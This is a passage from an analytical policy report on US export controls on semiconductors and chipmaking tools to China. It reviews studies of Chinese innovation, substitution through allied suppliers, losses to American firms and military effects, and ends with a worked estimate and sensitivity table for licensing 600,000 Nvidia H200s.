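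The 18 dropped categories are a good but imperfect comparison group. BIS dropped them partly because they mattered less to the military or because other countries also sold them, and the Chinese government may have cared less about making such goods at home. But most of the extra innovation came from companies that the state did not own, which makes subsidies a less likely explanation. The study is strong evidence that Chinese companies respond to controls with more research. It is much weaker evidence that the research succeeds, because patents are easier to produce than a working lithography machine.

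China replaced some American supplies with imports from America's allies. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found in *Throwing sand in the chips* that American measures reduced American chip exports to China while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Chinese buyers are also turning to allied suppliers for tools that remain uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond chips together in stacks, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. China's Naura unveiled a competing machine in March 2026.

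The controls on AI chips almost certainly enlarged Huawei's market, because Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it. But Beijing was prepared to create that market itself. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Chinese officials discouraged or limited purchases. The controls may have made them unwilling to depend on American supply. If so, lifting the controls now would not undo the effect.

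### What American companies lost

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what happened to American companies when BIS put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict in the 20 days after each announcement. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total across 156 companies.

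Using annual accounts, the researchers also compared affected suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to other Chinese customers. Over the next three years:

- revenue was 8.6 per cent lower;
- employment was 6.6 per cent lower;
- capital spending did not fall significantly;
- suppliers found no significant number of new customers in the United States or in allied countries to replace the Chinese ones.

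The affected suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, presumably because they feared breaking the rules by accident. The listed Chinese companies replaced the American suppliers they lost with Chinese ones.

These are average effects of listing particular customers, mostly in years before the AI boom, so they can't be used as estimates of what the AI chip rules cost. The researchers also left 17 cases out of their main results on revenue and jobs because the supplier's shares had not reacted much. This helps isolate the listings that mattered, but it tilts the sample towards companies that were badly hit. The researchers report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

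*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper on American controls on exports to Russia in 2014, supports the same conclusion. Affected companies also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and paid out less in wages. These effects are striking because Russia was a small market for most of the companies.

The largest figures come from models of hypothetical scenarios. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated that American chip companies would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year if they stopped trading with China altogether, which would go far beyond present controls. South Korean companies would gain about $21 billion and European ones $15 billion.

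There is less evidence about lost research, the harm that section 1752 makes most important. Lawfare argues that companies invest more in research when they can sell to a larger market, a well-established general finding. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* adds that chipmakers have huge fixed costs and need large sales to cover them. Neither shows how much research the chip controls have prevented.

CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* responds to the New York Fed study by arguing that a company's position relative to its foreign competitors matters most, and that a lost sale does less harm than a Chinese rival that learns from American technology and later takes the market. This argument is reasonable when no foreign company can supply the product instead. But the New York Fed study found that foreign suppliers' revenue rose, so for many goods the American company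 lost the sale and the Chinese customer got a substitute.

Nvidia loses little from the controls while demand for its chips exceeds supply, because it can sell them to other customers. CNAS (2026) argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for buyers in the United States and allied countries. Toolmakers such as Lam Research probably lose more, because they have had more trouble replacing Chinese customers.

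### Effects on the Chinese military

Officials most often cite limiting China's military capabilities as the purpose of the controls, but this purpose has the least public evidence of success. No published study shows that a Chinese weapon arrived later or performed worse because of the chip controls. Governments may know more from intelligence they have not published.

The public evidence is about purchases. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips, which shows that the controls did not stop such purchases completely. It does not show how the buyers used the chips or how many more they would have bought without the controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says that the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate power everything from missile simulations to surveillance of Uighurs, but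 the estimate counts only chips and does not record who used them.

Evidence from Russia is only a partial guide to whether the AI chip controls on China work, because the controls on Russia covered the ordinary chips in missiles and drones. The military case for the China controls depends on a judgement about what China's army would do with more computing power.

### Adding 600,000 H200s

The same data can help to judge a single licensing decision. Suppose the United States lets China have 600,000 H200s, close to the number of Nvidia chips that BIS has already approved. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic behind H100-equivalents, so the sale would add:

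600,000 × 1 = 600,000 H100-equivalents

Set against Huawei's estimated output for 2026, that is an increase of 68 per cent:

600,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 0.68

The table changes one assumption at a time. The second row uses Epoch's assumption that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing power.

| Assumption | Added H100-equivalents | Chinese output for comparison | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
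| All the H200s arrive, compared with Huawei's output | 600,000 | 880,000 | 68% |
| Other Chinese designers count too | 600,000 | 1.1 million | 55% |
| Only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM count | 600,000 | About 120,000 | 500% |
| Half the H200s replace chips that buyers would have smuggled or rented | 300,000 | 880,000 | 34% |
| Only 80,000 arrive | 80,000 | 880,000 | 9% |
| The United States sells 3 million | 3 million | 880,000 | 341% |

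The third row leaves out the 750,000 chips with ordinary memory that Huawei could still make after its foreign HBM ran out. Counting them would raise Huawei's output to about 500,000 H100-equivalents and reduce the increase to about 120 per cent. The fifth row is roughly what Nvidia's sales figures imply for the quarter to October 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) used the last figure to argue against the sales, saying that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That claim is consistent with Epoch's forecasts, but 3 million is several times the number of chips BIS has approved.

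The choice of unit matters less for the H200 than it did for the H20. Measured by memory bandwidth, 600,000 H200s would add about 75 per cent to Huawei's 2026 output.

The sale would take only 2.6 per cent of Nvidia's output for the year, leaving 22.4 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. But the ratio of Nvidia's supply to the rest of the world to China's combined supply from Huawei and Nvidia would fall from 26 to 1 to 15 to 1. People can call that a large loss or a harmless one, depending on how large a lead they think is enough.

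All these figures assume that Huawei makes as many chips either way. That is a fair assumption for 2026, because memory supply, rather than demand, limits Huawei's output. Later on, the sales might discourage investment in Chinese chips, as Huang hopes. If they cut Huawei's 2028 output by a fifth, from a million H100-equivalents to 800,000, and it stayed that far below its previous path, then after three years China would have lost as much computing power as it had gained from the sales. But Beijing would have to let American chips weaken an industry it has been paying to build since 2014, and it has so far kept most of the H200s out.
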